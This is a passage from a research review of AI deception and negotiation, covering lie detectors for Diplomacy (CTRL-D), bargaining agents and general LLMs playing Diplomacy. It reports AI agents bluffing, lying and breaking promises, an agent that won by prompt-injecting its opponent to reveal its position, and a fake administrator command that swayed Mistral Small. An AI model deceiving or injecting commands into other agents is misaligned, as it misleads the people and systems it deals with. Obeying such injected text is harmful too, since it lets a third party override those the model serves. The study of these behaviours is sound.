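Edge corresponds to Farrell and Rabin's test of whether a promise is self-signalling. Austria's promise fails this test because Austria would benefit from being believed even if it were about to attack. Their other test is whether Austria would rather hold than attack once Italy has agreed. None of the three measures compares those two options directly, although Italy probably needs that comparison most.

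CTRL-D uses a small neural network to estimate the probability that a message is deceptive. The network combines the bait, switch and edge values with a list of numbers that a language model called BERT produces from the message's text. The researchers trained CTRL-D on about 1,800 messages from Peskov's games.

Different detectors would find different things in Austria's request:

| Evidence | What it shows | Likely verdict |
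|---|---|---|
| Wording, using the cues from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* | A polite request with no plans beyond this turn | Not very suspicious |
| Austria's predicted orders | An attack on Trieste, if that is what Cicero predicts, where the message implies a hold | Suspicious |
| Bait, switch and edge | An attractive offer that would hurt Italy and help Austria if Austria attacked | Suspicious |
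| Wording and the three values together (CTRL-D) | All of this except the predicted orders | Deceptive, in the researchers' illustration |

Austria may not have lied. Turkey may really be about to attack Serbia, and Austria never says that it will leave Trieste alone. The detector treats the request for support as an implied promise to hold. A program that only looked for false statements could miss the threat to Trieste.

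### Wording, incentives and both together

The main test used 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, including 80 lies. The table also includes the earlier results for human recipients and the neural network, which may be based on a different selection of messages.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | 25.2% | 20.3% |
| Neural network using conversation and relative power | 26.3% | 17.1% |
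| Llama, given the message, board and predicted orders | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, checking whether the predicted orders match the message | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama, given bait, switch and edge | 8.1% | 57.5% |
| Separate thresholds for bait, switch and edge | 14.0% | 42.9% |
| Weighted sum of bait, switch and edge | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with a stronger text model | 76.7% | 41.3% |

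Of the 20 messages CTRL-D flagged, 19 were lies, but with so few cases, its true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. It also missed 61 lies, so a message it doesn't flag isn't much safer than any other. About 6% of unflagged messages were lies, compared with 8% of the whole test set.

Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, did little better than chance. Its warnings were right 9.5% of the time, or 8.1% when it received the three values, compared with 8% for random warnings. It often treated a departure from Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of lying, though a player usually has several reasonable moves. The test used the small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

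The simple rules based only on incentives also did poorly. They come from preliminary experiments, and their recall figures are consistent with a test containing 14 lies, but not 80. A more complex rule combining the three values might have done better.

CTRL-D clearly relies on wording. When the researchers replaced BERT with a stronger text model, RoBERTa, and left the rest of the system unchanged, CTRL-D caught about 33 lies instead of 19, with about ten false alarms instead of one. They describe the Llama tests as language-only baselines, but Llama also received the board and Cicero's predicted orders. No one has tested CTRL-D without bait, switch and edge, so we can't tell how much the incentives add to what it detects from wording alone.

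CTRL-D missed 61 lies. Of these, 41 contained no proposal that the program could translate into orders, and it mistranslated the proposals in the other 20. Correcting those translations by hand raised the number of lies caught from 19 to 24, so most of the 20 still went undetected.

Some of CTRL-D's success may also come from learning how particular people write, because its training and test messages came from the same twelve games. Niculae and colleagues avoided this problem by never testing a program on a game it had trained on. CTRL-D did less well on a larger collection of games from Meta. It flagged 1.4% of the messages there, and human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its warnings.

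*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) provides separate evidence that it helps to consider players' messages together with their incentives. Its method finds agreements in the messages, then uses Cicero's estimates of the available actions to judge which coalitions make sense for their members. It predicted coalitions between human players significantly better than methods based on approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own moves. However, this result is about predicting who will cooperate, which is a different task from detecting lies.

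### Suspicious offers and sincere changes of plan

An offer that favours the speaker can still be honest. In the main test, CTRL-D raised one false alarm, over a message in which Germany encouraged Russia to move into Galicia and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise. It may have wanted Russia's help later, and a calculation about the current turn can easily undervalue that help.

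A high value for switch is also a weak warning by itself. Allies often have to leave something exposed to cooperate, so a useful promise will often hurt the listener if the speaker breaks it. If Italy refused every offer that put Trieste at risk, it would turn down many good alliances along with the bad ones.

Some broken promises are hard to predict from incentives because they don't benefit the speaker. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies language models that announce an action publicly and then choose what to do. It sorts their broken promises by the effect on the speaker and the group. Its categories include "altruistic" ones, which help the group but not the speaker, and "sabotaging" ones, which help neither. A detector that checks for an advantage to the speaker would tend to miss both.

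Allies can also change their plans after making a sincere promise. In their earlier study of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, but then moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. If Germany meant what it said, the message contained no lie to detect. But England could perhaps have seen the French threat on the board and realised that Germany might need its unit elsewhere.

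The two tests of CTRL-D would classify this promise differently. Peskov's players labelled their own messages, so Germany's promise would count as truthful. The reviewers of Meta's games compared promises with the final orders, so they would probably call it deceptive. The 95% and 72.7% figures therefore measure partly different things. A detector that predicts broken promises would help England more than one that detects lies, because England is left without German help whether or not Germany was sincere.

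## Bargaining experiments that separate the offer from its wording

When Austria asks Italy for support in Diplomacy, the deal is hard to separate from its wording. The two are easier to separate when people haggle over a bicycle, because the offer is a number and the seller can put $150 or $200 into the same sentence. Researchers can have one program choose the price and another write the sentence, then change one and keep the other fixed.

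### One network that did everything

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained a single neural network both to choose offers and to word them. (Mike Lewis later helped build Cicero.) In its game, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, with the full set worth 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The network learned from 5,808 conversations between people to predict what a player with given values would say next.

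This imitator wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers tried two remedies. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the network practised against a frozen copy of the imitator and learned from its scores. In the second, the network drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the draft with the best average result.

| Agent | Its score against the imitator | Its score against people | People's score against it | Deals with people |
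|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With looking ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Most of the gains disappeared against people. The agent with both remedies averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but it failed to reach one so often that it ended up slightly behind the plain imitator. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people preferred zero points to giving in. The imitator it had practised against was more willing to yield. DORA, which learned Diplomacy through self-play, had a similar problem with people.

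Lewis and colleagues also found that their agents pretended to want items that were worth nothing to them. In one game, the agent valued only the two hats. It began with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else", as though it wanted the four books too. When the person refused, it gave up the books and kept the hats, scoring 10 out of 10 to the person's 6. The researchers say the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

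The method scores each message by the outcome it is likely to produce, so it could favour such bluffs when they lead to better deals. But asking for nearly everything is also a common way to open a negotiation, and Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the plain imitator did it. Because one network produced both the demand and its wording, they couldn't change one alone to see whether the bluffing stopped.

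### Choosing the move before the words

Reinforcement learning can also ruin an agent's language, because repeating one sentence may earn more points than talking sensibly. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, tried to prevent this by splitting the agent into three parts:

1. A parser reduces each incoming message to a short code, so that "How about 150?" becomes *propose(150)*.
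2. A manager chooses a code for the reply, such as *counter(245)*.
3. A generator finds a sentence that people used in a similar situation and inserts the new price.

Cicero's intents are a later version of this idea. The manager handles only codes, so rewards can change its prices without garbling its sentences.

The researchers collected 6,682 conversations about goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist, then paid online workers to bargain with the bots. In the table, a bot's gain is 1 if it gets its target price and 0 if the price is halfway between the two sides' targets. The gains seem to cover only completed deals. The last column is a rough recalculation that counts each failure as −1, as the researchers did in training.

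| Negotiator | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Gain per deal | Deals | Gain with failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 |
| Imitates codes | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 |
| Imitates codes, with prices set by rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 |
| Words, trained for gain | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 |
| Codes, trained for gain | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 |
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 |

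Among bots trained to imitate people, those that separated strategy from wording got better prices and made more deals. The word-based bot often said "I can do that" because people say it so often in negotiations, so it agreed to poor prices.

Separating the offer from its wording also helped preserve the bot's language during reinforcement learning. After the word-based bot was trained for gain, three sentences made up 82% of its messages, and people rated the code-based bot as much more human. Part of this advantage may come from the code-based bot's generator, which reused human sentences, while the word-based bot had to write its own.

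Separating the offer from its wording didn't produce a better strategy. Both bots trained to maximize their gain learned to insist on their target price, and most people walked away without a deal. The code-based bot reached even fewer deals than the word-based one. He et al. blame the simulated partner used in training, which usually agreed after a few refusals.

The third bot in the table did better by following a simple rule. Whenever it made a counteroffer, it split the difference between the two sides' prices. This rule is part of the planner, but it works partly because people get annoyed with a partner who won't compromise. As in Cicero, the planner needed some social knowledge to choose its offers.

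### Letting a program set the price

In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) found that language models were poor at choosing prices. The researchers used real price histories for 930 Amazon products. The buyer had a secret budget of 80% of the product's highest past price, and the seller had a secret cost equal to its lowest. Buyers typically opened by bidding 80% to 100% of their budget, and many ended up exceeding it. All 14 models tested as buyers, including GPT-4, lost money overall.

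The researchers then took pricing away from the models. A program opened at half the budget and raised its bid by the same amount each turn, accepting any price from the seller that was no higher than its next bid. With T as the maximum number of turns, the bid on turn t was:

bid = (0.5 + 0.5 × t/T) × budget

The language model wrote only the message that went with each bid. The table shows the buyer's profit as a share of the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost, averaged over the negotiations that the models completed in the required format. A profit of 1 means the buyer paid exactly the seller's cost.

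| Model playing the buyer | Deals, own prices | Deals, program's prices | Profit, own prices | Profit, program's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 14% | 88% | −0.03 | 2.27 |
| Yi-6B | 27% | 83% | −0.22 | 1.97 |
| Yi-34B | 34% | 90% | −0.17 | 1.84 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47% | 86% | −0.55 | 1.77 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 31% | 78% | −0.42 | 1.53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32% | 76% | −0.13 | 1.24 |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 83% | −1.16 | 1.08 |

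(The deal rates cover only products for which the budget exceeded the cost.)

The improvement is huge, but an average profit above 1 means that the seller often sold at a loss. Suppose a typical product has a highest price of $100 and costs the seller $51, and the buyer's budget is $80. The program opens at $40, which is below the seller's cost. A sensible seller would refuse, but if this one accepts, the buyer's profit is (80 − 40)/(80 − 51), or 1.38. The seller in every game was GPT-3.5, which Xia and colleagues call vulnerable. The program's simple rule might do much worse against a seller that refused to sell below cost.

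In the last column, every model used the same pricing rule, yet Phi-2 earned about twice as much as Qwen-7B, so the messages may have mattered. But polished writing doesn't explain Phi-2's success, because it was a small model specialised for coding and had no chat training. A few products could also have distorted the averages, because the profit measure becomes extreme when cost and budget are nearly equal. The main comparison doesn't include a buyer that sent only prices, which would have shown whether the messages helped at all.

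The models in this test are old, and even then the evidence was mixed. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng et al., 2024) found that lightly prompted models bargained much as economic theory predicts for rational agents. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes another case of overspending, in which an agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900. A fixed spending limit outside the language model would have prevented that purchase, however persuasive the seller was.

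### Letting a game solver choose the day or the tone

A planner can also choose how an agent speaks. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation as a game in which each move is an instruction to a language model. The solver looks for instructions that neither side would gain by changing alone. The language model then writes a message that follows the chosen instruction, and another model estimates each side's payoff at the end of the conversation.

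The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, used three games. The table shows how much one player gained on average, over 200 games of each type, by following the solver when the other had no guidance.

| Game | What the solver chooses | Gain from using the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | The day to propose | 0.037 |
| Trading fruit | A tone, such as assertive or submissive | 0.038 |
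| Debate | An appeal to logic, character or emotion | 0.106 |

In the scheduling game, the solver chooses the offer and the language model words it. In the fruit game, the solver chooses the manner of the message and the language model decides the trade. The solver's choices produced gains in both games, but the games are too different to compare the size of those gains. In the debate game, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the win rate rose by about 11 percentage points.

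However, tone and offer were not fully separate, since a model told to sound submissive may also offer more fruit. And the payoffs came from a language model, which may not respond to tone as a human trader or debate audience would.

Gemp and colleagues also trained a small network to copy the solver's choices, which would save running the solver each time. They calculated that a rational player would choose the trained version over the unguided model about 76% of the time when trading fruit but only 44% of the time when scheduling. They suspect that the network's summary of the conversation captured the tone but little about which day would suit both sides.

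### Warm agents reached more deals

The strongest evidence that manner matters comes from *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). It reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other about 120,000 times. The figures below come from this version of the paper. According to MIT Sloan, the version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

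Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The lease and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (such as assertiveness and competitive tactics).

The researchers used regression to estimate how the two ratings were related to results. For the lease and job negotiations, their estimates imply these differences between the bottom and top of each scale:

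| Result | Warmth, 0 to 100 | Dominance, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Rises from 57% to 73% | No clear change |
| Points, counting failures | About 260 higher | No clear change |
| Points when there is a deal | About 60 lower | About 40 higher |

An agent with both ratings at zero averaged about 1,200 points, or 1,800 when it reached a deal. Warm agents earned slightly fewer points per deal but more on average, because they reached more deals. In the chair negotiations, warmth was also linked to an increase in the estimated chance of a deal from 55% to 73%, but neither trait had a clear relationship with the price.

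These results don't isolate wording, because the instructions also shaped the offers. One very warm set, "Mr. Nice Guy", told its agent to offer the seller $0 and free help for a table. The most dominant set, "The Art of the Deal", called for threats, lies and extreme opening demands. Another set, rated zero for both traits, told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. Some cold agents may have done badly because their strategy was bad.

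Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in each result. Much of the rest probably came from the other side's instructions and each agent's assigned role.

The best all-round agent was instructed to plan thoroughly before it spoke, working out its goals, its price limits, the other side's likely priorities and a strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how the other side felt afterwards.

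Another agent claimed the most value by using prompt injection, inserting commands into its messages that made the other model reveal its bargaining position. The other agents rated their dealings with it among the worst in the competition. These low ratings didn't matter much in single encounters, but an ally treated this way would have a good reason to leave.

A dramatic manner can help too. Bianchi et al. (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found that agents improved their payoffs by 20% against GPT-4 when they pretended to be desperate. This also mixes manner with content, since pretending to be desperate involves a false claim about the speaker's situation as well as a change in tone.

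### Newer attempts to vary one part

*FishBargain* (2025) describes an assistant for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Its planner chooses an action and a way of speaking, a separate step draws a price from an allowed range, and a language model writes the message. Researchers could in principle hold the price fixed while changing the way of speaking.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) focuses on the effect of the message. The researchers trained a model to revise a buyer's messages so that the seller would be more likely to accept or lower the price. They report that this significantly improved the buyer's results on the Amazon task. Cicero's value filter also judged messages by the expected response, but it chose among finished drafts instead of training the model that wrote them.

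In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the planning inside language models by giving them feedback based on economic measures of how well they had bargained. The researchers report better results and more awareness of the opponent. Since the same model also wrote the messages, its wording may have improved along with its offers.

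In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared people with four language models, both in ordinary conversation and with numerical offers only. The numbers-only condition is a useful control that Xia's main comparison lacked. But the paper's two new measures track when negotiators concede and how rigid they are, not whether a particular message changed the other side's mind.

Nobody seems to have compared all four combinations of a good or bad pricing rule with good or bad wording. The experiment would be cheap to run with language models on both sides. The wording would have to leave the terms unchanged, because a friendly message that adds free delivery is also a better offer.

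### Persuasion with little to bargain over

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests persuasion with little strategic bargaining. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The experts could choose their issues, do research in advance and earn bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems remained more persuasive even after the experts practised against the AI that had beaten them.

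The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to how much information the AI could supply and how quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that the AI's advantage didn't depend on more charming wording.

The result is strong evidence that an AI system can persuade people better than Cicero, which was less persuasive than the people it played against. But extra information is probably less useful in Diplomacy, because both players can see the whole board and the main question is whether to trust the speaker.

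The experiments don't show whether the same systems could build alliances, where the listener may have a competing offer and stands to lose if the persuader breaks its word.

### Why a third party changes the problem

In a two-party negotiation, each side compares an offer with having no deal. When there is a third party, the alternative may be a deal with them, and they can change that alternative while the first two are still talking.

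The pricing program shows how a good strategy can fail for this reason. Suppose, for illustration, its budget is $80, the seller's cost is $51 and the negotiation lasts up to ten turns. The program opens at $40 and raises its bid by $4 a turn. A seller with no other buyers may wait until the bid passes $51. But if a second buyer opens at $60, the seller can accept at once, five turns before the program would have bid that much. The program bargains as well as before but loses the sale because it ignores the rival.

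The choice of partner also matters. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller deals with several buyers whose budgets it can't see. One buyer can afford the full list price of $34.99, but another can spend at most $17.64, less than the item cost the seller, so no amount of persuasion could make a sale to that buyer profitable. The seller gives each buyer almost the same short refusal to go below the list price, so its main decision is whom to address next.

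The benefits of warmth may not carry over to the majority game with Austria, Italy and Turkey either. In a two-party negotiation, warmth can help both sides avoid a failure, but in the majority game one player is always left out when the other two agree to split the prize. If all three became equally warm, each would still be in the winning pair two times in three on average. Warmth would help a player only by making it a more attractive partner than a rival, and the competition between pairs of agents didn't test that effect.

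A bluff is also harder to maintain with more listeners. The agent that pretended to want the books had to convince only one person. With a third player, it might have to show the same interest in books to both of the others, or risk that they would compare what it had told them.

These bargaining games end when the two sides agree. The buyer can't keep both the money and the bicycle, so neither side has to worry about betrayal the way allies in Diplomacy do.

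## Diplomacy played by general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now play full games of Diplomacy, including writing messages to other players. One network chooses the moves and writes the messages, whereas Cicero used separate parts for these tasks.

A model that plans in words can plan a message's tone or decide to keep a move secret, which Cicero's planner couldn't do. But an ordinary language model doesn't calculate the value of each option, and researchers can't easily weaken its planning without also affecting its language.

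Even when one network writes both the messages and the orders, the two may not agree. The model usually writes them in response to separate requests, and it has only the information that the surrounding program passes from one request to the next. The simplest design relies on prompting alone, describing the game to the model and asking for a move. Other designs add a memory and a routine for reflecting on plans, or train the model further on moves.

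### Richelieu's memory and goals

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, built an agent that used no records of human games. On each turn, a language model such as GPT-4 works through five steps:

1. It guesses what the other players want and which of them are potential allies or enemies.
2. It sets itself a goal, looks up similar situations in its memory, and revises the goal in light of how they turned out.
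3. It negotiates. Before writing to a player, it considers whether that player is lying and whether it needs to deceive him.
4. It chooses its orders.
5. It stores the turn in memory, with a rating of the goal that it updates as the game goes on.

Richelieu built its memory by playing against copies of itself. Guan and colleagues compare two similar positions in which Richelieu, as France, was winning a war against Austria while Russia grew stronger in the east. Without the memory, Richelieu kept attacking Austria, and Russia won the game. With it, Richelieu offered Austria peace and a swap of supply centres so that Austria could face Russia, and Richelieu finished with the most centres.

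Richelieu also played Cicero with messages allowed. When Richelieu held four of the seven seats, it won 6.8% of games per seat, compared with Cicero's 6.0%. With three seats, it won 6.7% to Cicero's 6.1%. If each comparison covered 1,000 games, the team's usual number, chance could easily explain these gaps. Richelieu led more of the drawn games, which is harder to attribute to chance. No people took part, and Cicero had learned to interpret messages written by people, so messages written by GPT-4 may have put it at a disadvantage.

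The researchers started with GPT-4 alone and added the other parts of their agent one at a time to see what each contributed. Their agent played three seats and Cicero played four.

| What the agent had | Wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + guesses about the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| + goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| + negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + memory and reflection | 5.2% | 48.7% |
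| + experience from self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Setting goals raised the win rate most, by 2.6 points. The negotiation steps added only half a point but cut eliminations by 8 points, so they may have helped the agent survive more than win. These steps include checking other players' statements for lies, so the results don't measure persuasion alone. The fixed order also affects how much each component appears to contribute. The guesses about other players appear to add almost nothing in the second row, but the goals in the third row build on them.

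### DipLLM's training on moves

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, worked only on planning. Their agent plays no-press Diplomacy, so it never writes to anyone.

A player with five units and about 26 options for each has 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, possible sets of orders. DipLLM chooses for one unit at a time, taking account of the orders it has already given, so it makes five choices among about 26 options each. The researchers used piKL, the algorithm behind Cicero's planner, to rate orders in simulated games, and then trained the language model to favour the highly rated ones. DipLLM can therefore use some of what the planner found without searching during play.

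The researchers tested both changes by having one agent play against six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates human moves. The table shows the lone agent's average score.

| | No training on moves | Trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Orders all units at once | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Orders one unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Training raised the score fourfold in the first row and threefold in the second, so the effects of the two changes roughly multiply. But both changes concern planning, so the result can't show how planning combines with persuasion.

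DipLLM averaged 23.0% in a mixed group of agents, compared with 20.8% for a version of Cicero without search or conversation. When Xu and colleagues restored the search and put one DipLLM against six Ciceros, DipLLM still won more than its one-in-seven share. This is a strong result for Diplomacy without conversation, but it doesn't show that DipLLM would beat the version of Cicero that played people.

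Xu and colleagues also built an agent from prompts alone, using techniques described in *Richelieu*, but it played so badly that they left it out of the main comparison. This is hard to reconcile with Guan and colleagues' report that Richelieu beat Cicero and five other agents in games without messages. Xu and colleagues' version may have lacked the experience that Richelieu gained from self-play, or used a weaker language model.

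### A way to test any model

*Democratizing Diplomacy* comes closest to testing prompting alone. The researchers built a harness, a program that connects a language model to the game, and used it to test models with no special training in Diplomacy.

The harness turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't own, with a route to each. The published example describes an Italian army in Venice with an Austrian fleet next door in Trieste. (It also lists Tyrolia as an unclaimed supply centre, which it isn't on the standard board.)

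The models negotiate for three rounds, all writing at the same time, either privately or to everybody. Each model also keeps a private diary, in which it is prompted to summarise the negotiations, state its plans, say whether it intends to carry out the moves it has agreed to, and rate every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. It then reasons about its options and writes its orders. If a reply is unusable, the harness tries again, and if that also fails, it orders the unit to hold.

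For the main ranking, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The games ran to 1925 at the latest, and the score was:

years survived + supply centres + years left after a win

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. If France reaches 1925 with 10 centres, it scores 25 + 10 = 35. If it wins in 1915 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

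These are the scores from August 2025. The margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
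| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six models are too close to rank, but they clearly did better than the bottom five. Every opponent was a copy of one weak model, so a high score may reflect skill at beating weak players more than at keeping a capable ally. The scores also can't be compared with Cicero's. The peer-reviewed version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, published in 2026, lists the same 2025 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

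Prompts also had a large effect. Models tended to leave their units in place, so the researchers wrote increasingly forceful instructions to attack. With the most forceful version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, compared with three of ten before. The first of these prompts also included an instruction to support the model's own attacks before those of its allies. The simpler prompts used for the ranking already included an instruction to "expand aggressively", so the ranking doesn't show how models would play if they chose their own style.

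### Did messages help?

Other players gave o3 much friendlier labels than they gave Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. The researchers repeated the test without messages to check whether good relationships were lowering o3's score by making it less likely to attack friendly players. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1.

Only the second lead is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that messages changed the size of the lead. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the 2.45-point difference between the two leads, so chance could easily have produced it. The comparison also measures only the gap between the two models, so it doesn't show whether either did better with messages than without.

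### Promises the models broke

The researchers also counted broken promises by four models, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and sorted them by type, and another checked whether the next orders kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

| Broken promises, by type | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
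|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* calls these "betrayal rates" and suggests that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence may explain much of the pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and Mistral Small held its units in place 59% of the time under the original prompts. But a model can keep a promise of support only by writing an order that exactly matches another player's move. The prompt for writing orders didn't list the ways to support other players' units and told models to work these out themselves. Devstral-Small rarely ordered support at all, and many of its attempts were invalid.

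The differences between models are harder to explain by the kinds of promises they made. Kimi-K2 broke nearly half of its promises of defence, and Gemini fewer than a fifth. Kimi-K2 also proposed many more joint attacks, but with Gemini's mix of promises it would still have broken about 48% of its promises overall.

The judging is a weak point. The researchers checked it by running GPT-4o on 50 messages at three randomness settings, and the three runs agreed 84% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore fairly consistent, but a person might still disagree with it about what counts as a promise.

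### How easily a model changed its mind about an enemy

In another experiment, the researchers set up a position in 1920 in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve its standing, using a method the researchers chose. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey, with 20 trials per method, and Mistral Small played all the other powers.

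Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. The researchers called the apology "sincere" in the prompt, but the model apologised because they had told it to. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most persuasive models. GPT-4.1 mini had no success with ordinary methods.

In the sixth method, Turkey inserted a line that looked like an administrator's command and told the recipient to obey. This worked 31% of the time overall, compared with 11% for lies. It also moved the labels more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. No human player would fall for such a command, so the result reflects a weakness of Mistral Small as a language model and provides little evidence about how people form alliances.

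An attempt counted as a success if the recipient stopped labelling Turkey an enemy, even if the new label was only "unfriendly". The experiment didn't measure whether anyone then supported a Turkish unit. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a stricter measure of persuasion in games with Cicero, because the recipient had to change its orders.

### The public games

Alex Duffy, who co-wrote *Democratizing Diplomacy*, first ran similar games for the technology publisher Every, which streamed them on Twitch in June 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models and allows each player up to five messages per negotiation phase. According to the article announcing the games, the most successful models learned to lie and betray.

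The best-known stories from these games concern OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude. *AI Diplomacy*, the makers' summary on Product Hunt, says that o3 became "a master manipulator" and that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when losing. Parrott's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*, a newsletter from Every, likewise describes the Claude models as unable to stop cooperating when survival required deception. Both accounts are impressions of memorable games and don't count how often each model lied.

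The later measurements neither confirm nor refute these stories, because the count of broken promises did not include o3 or Claude. Most models increasingly labelled the other players as enemies as they gained supply centres, but Claude Opus 4 did not, which fits the stories. The results for the four models whose promises the researchers tracked do not support the claim that betrayers do best. Kimi-K2 broke the most promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, but their scores were almost the same.

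*Democratizing Diplomacy* also includes anecdotes about Kimi-K2. When it played France against the weak Devstral-Small, it bullied Italy into withdrawing its armies and later invaded. When it played Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire and was eliminated two years later. The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones. That may be right, but Kimi-K2's country and position also differed between the two games.

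### Do models negotiate like people?

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label messages from about 4,000 games between people. The labels covered eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. On a sample of 128 messages, the model's labels agreed moderately well with those of three experts.

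All eight tactics were more common among players who gained supply centres that year. The link was strongest for discussing moves (a correlation of 0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Even discussing moves accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Li and colleagues predicted with 61% accuracy whether a player would gain centres, based on the tactics and message length, compared with 50% for guessing.

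These results suggest that strategic and friendly talk are both associated with success, but not that either causes it. A player who is doing well has more units to discuss and is a more attractive ally. People who wrote more also used more of every tactic, so the effect of a tactic is hard to separate from the effect of writing a lot, although the researchers tried to adjust for length.

Three language models then each replied to 1,000 situations from the human games. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people's mix of tactics. A small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest away, and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three did poorly at expressing personal thoughts and reassuring the other player.

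Training on 18,420 messages from turns when the writer was gaining ground made the models' tactics more like people's. But Li and colleagues didn't have the trained models play full games, so nobody knows whether the training would help them win more allies. Cicero's messages were human-like but still less persuasive than people's.

### Do private notes show where a deception began?

A private note can contain a player's reasons and plans to mislead, which Cicero's intents could not. It therefore seems to offer the record of the player's thinking that was missing from the disputes over Cicero's messages. But the diary in *Democratizing Diplomacy* summarises negotiations that have already taken place, while Cicero's intents came before its messages.

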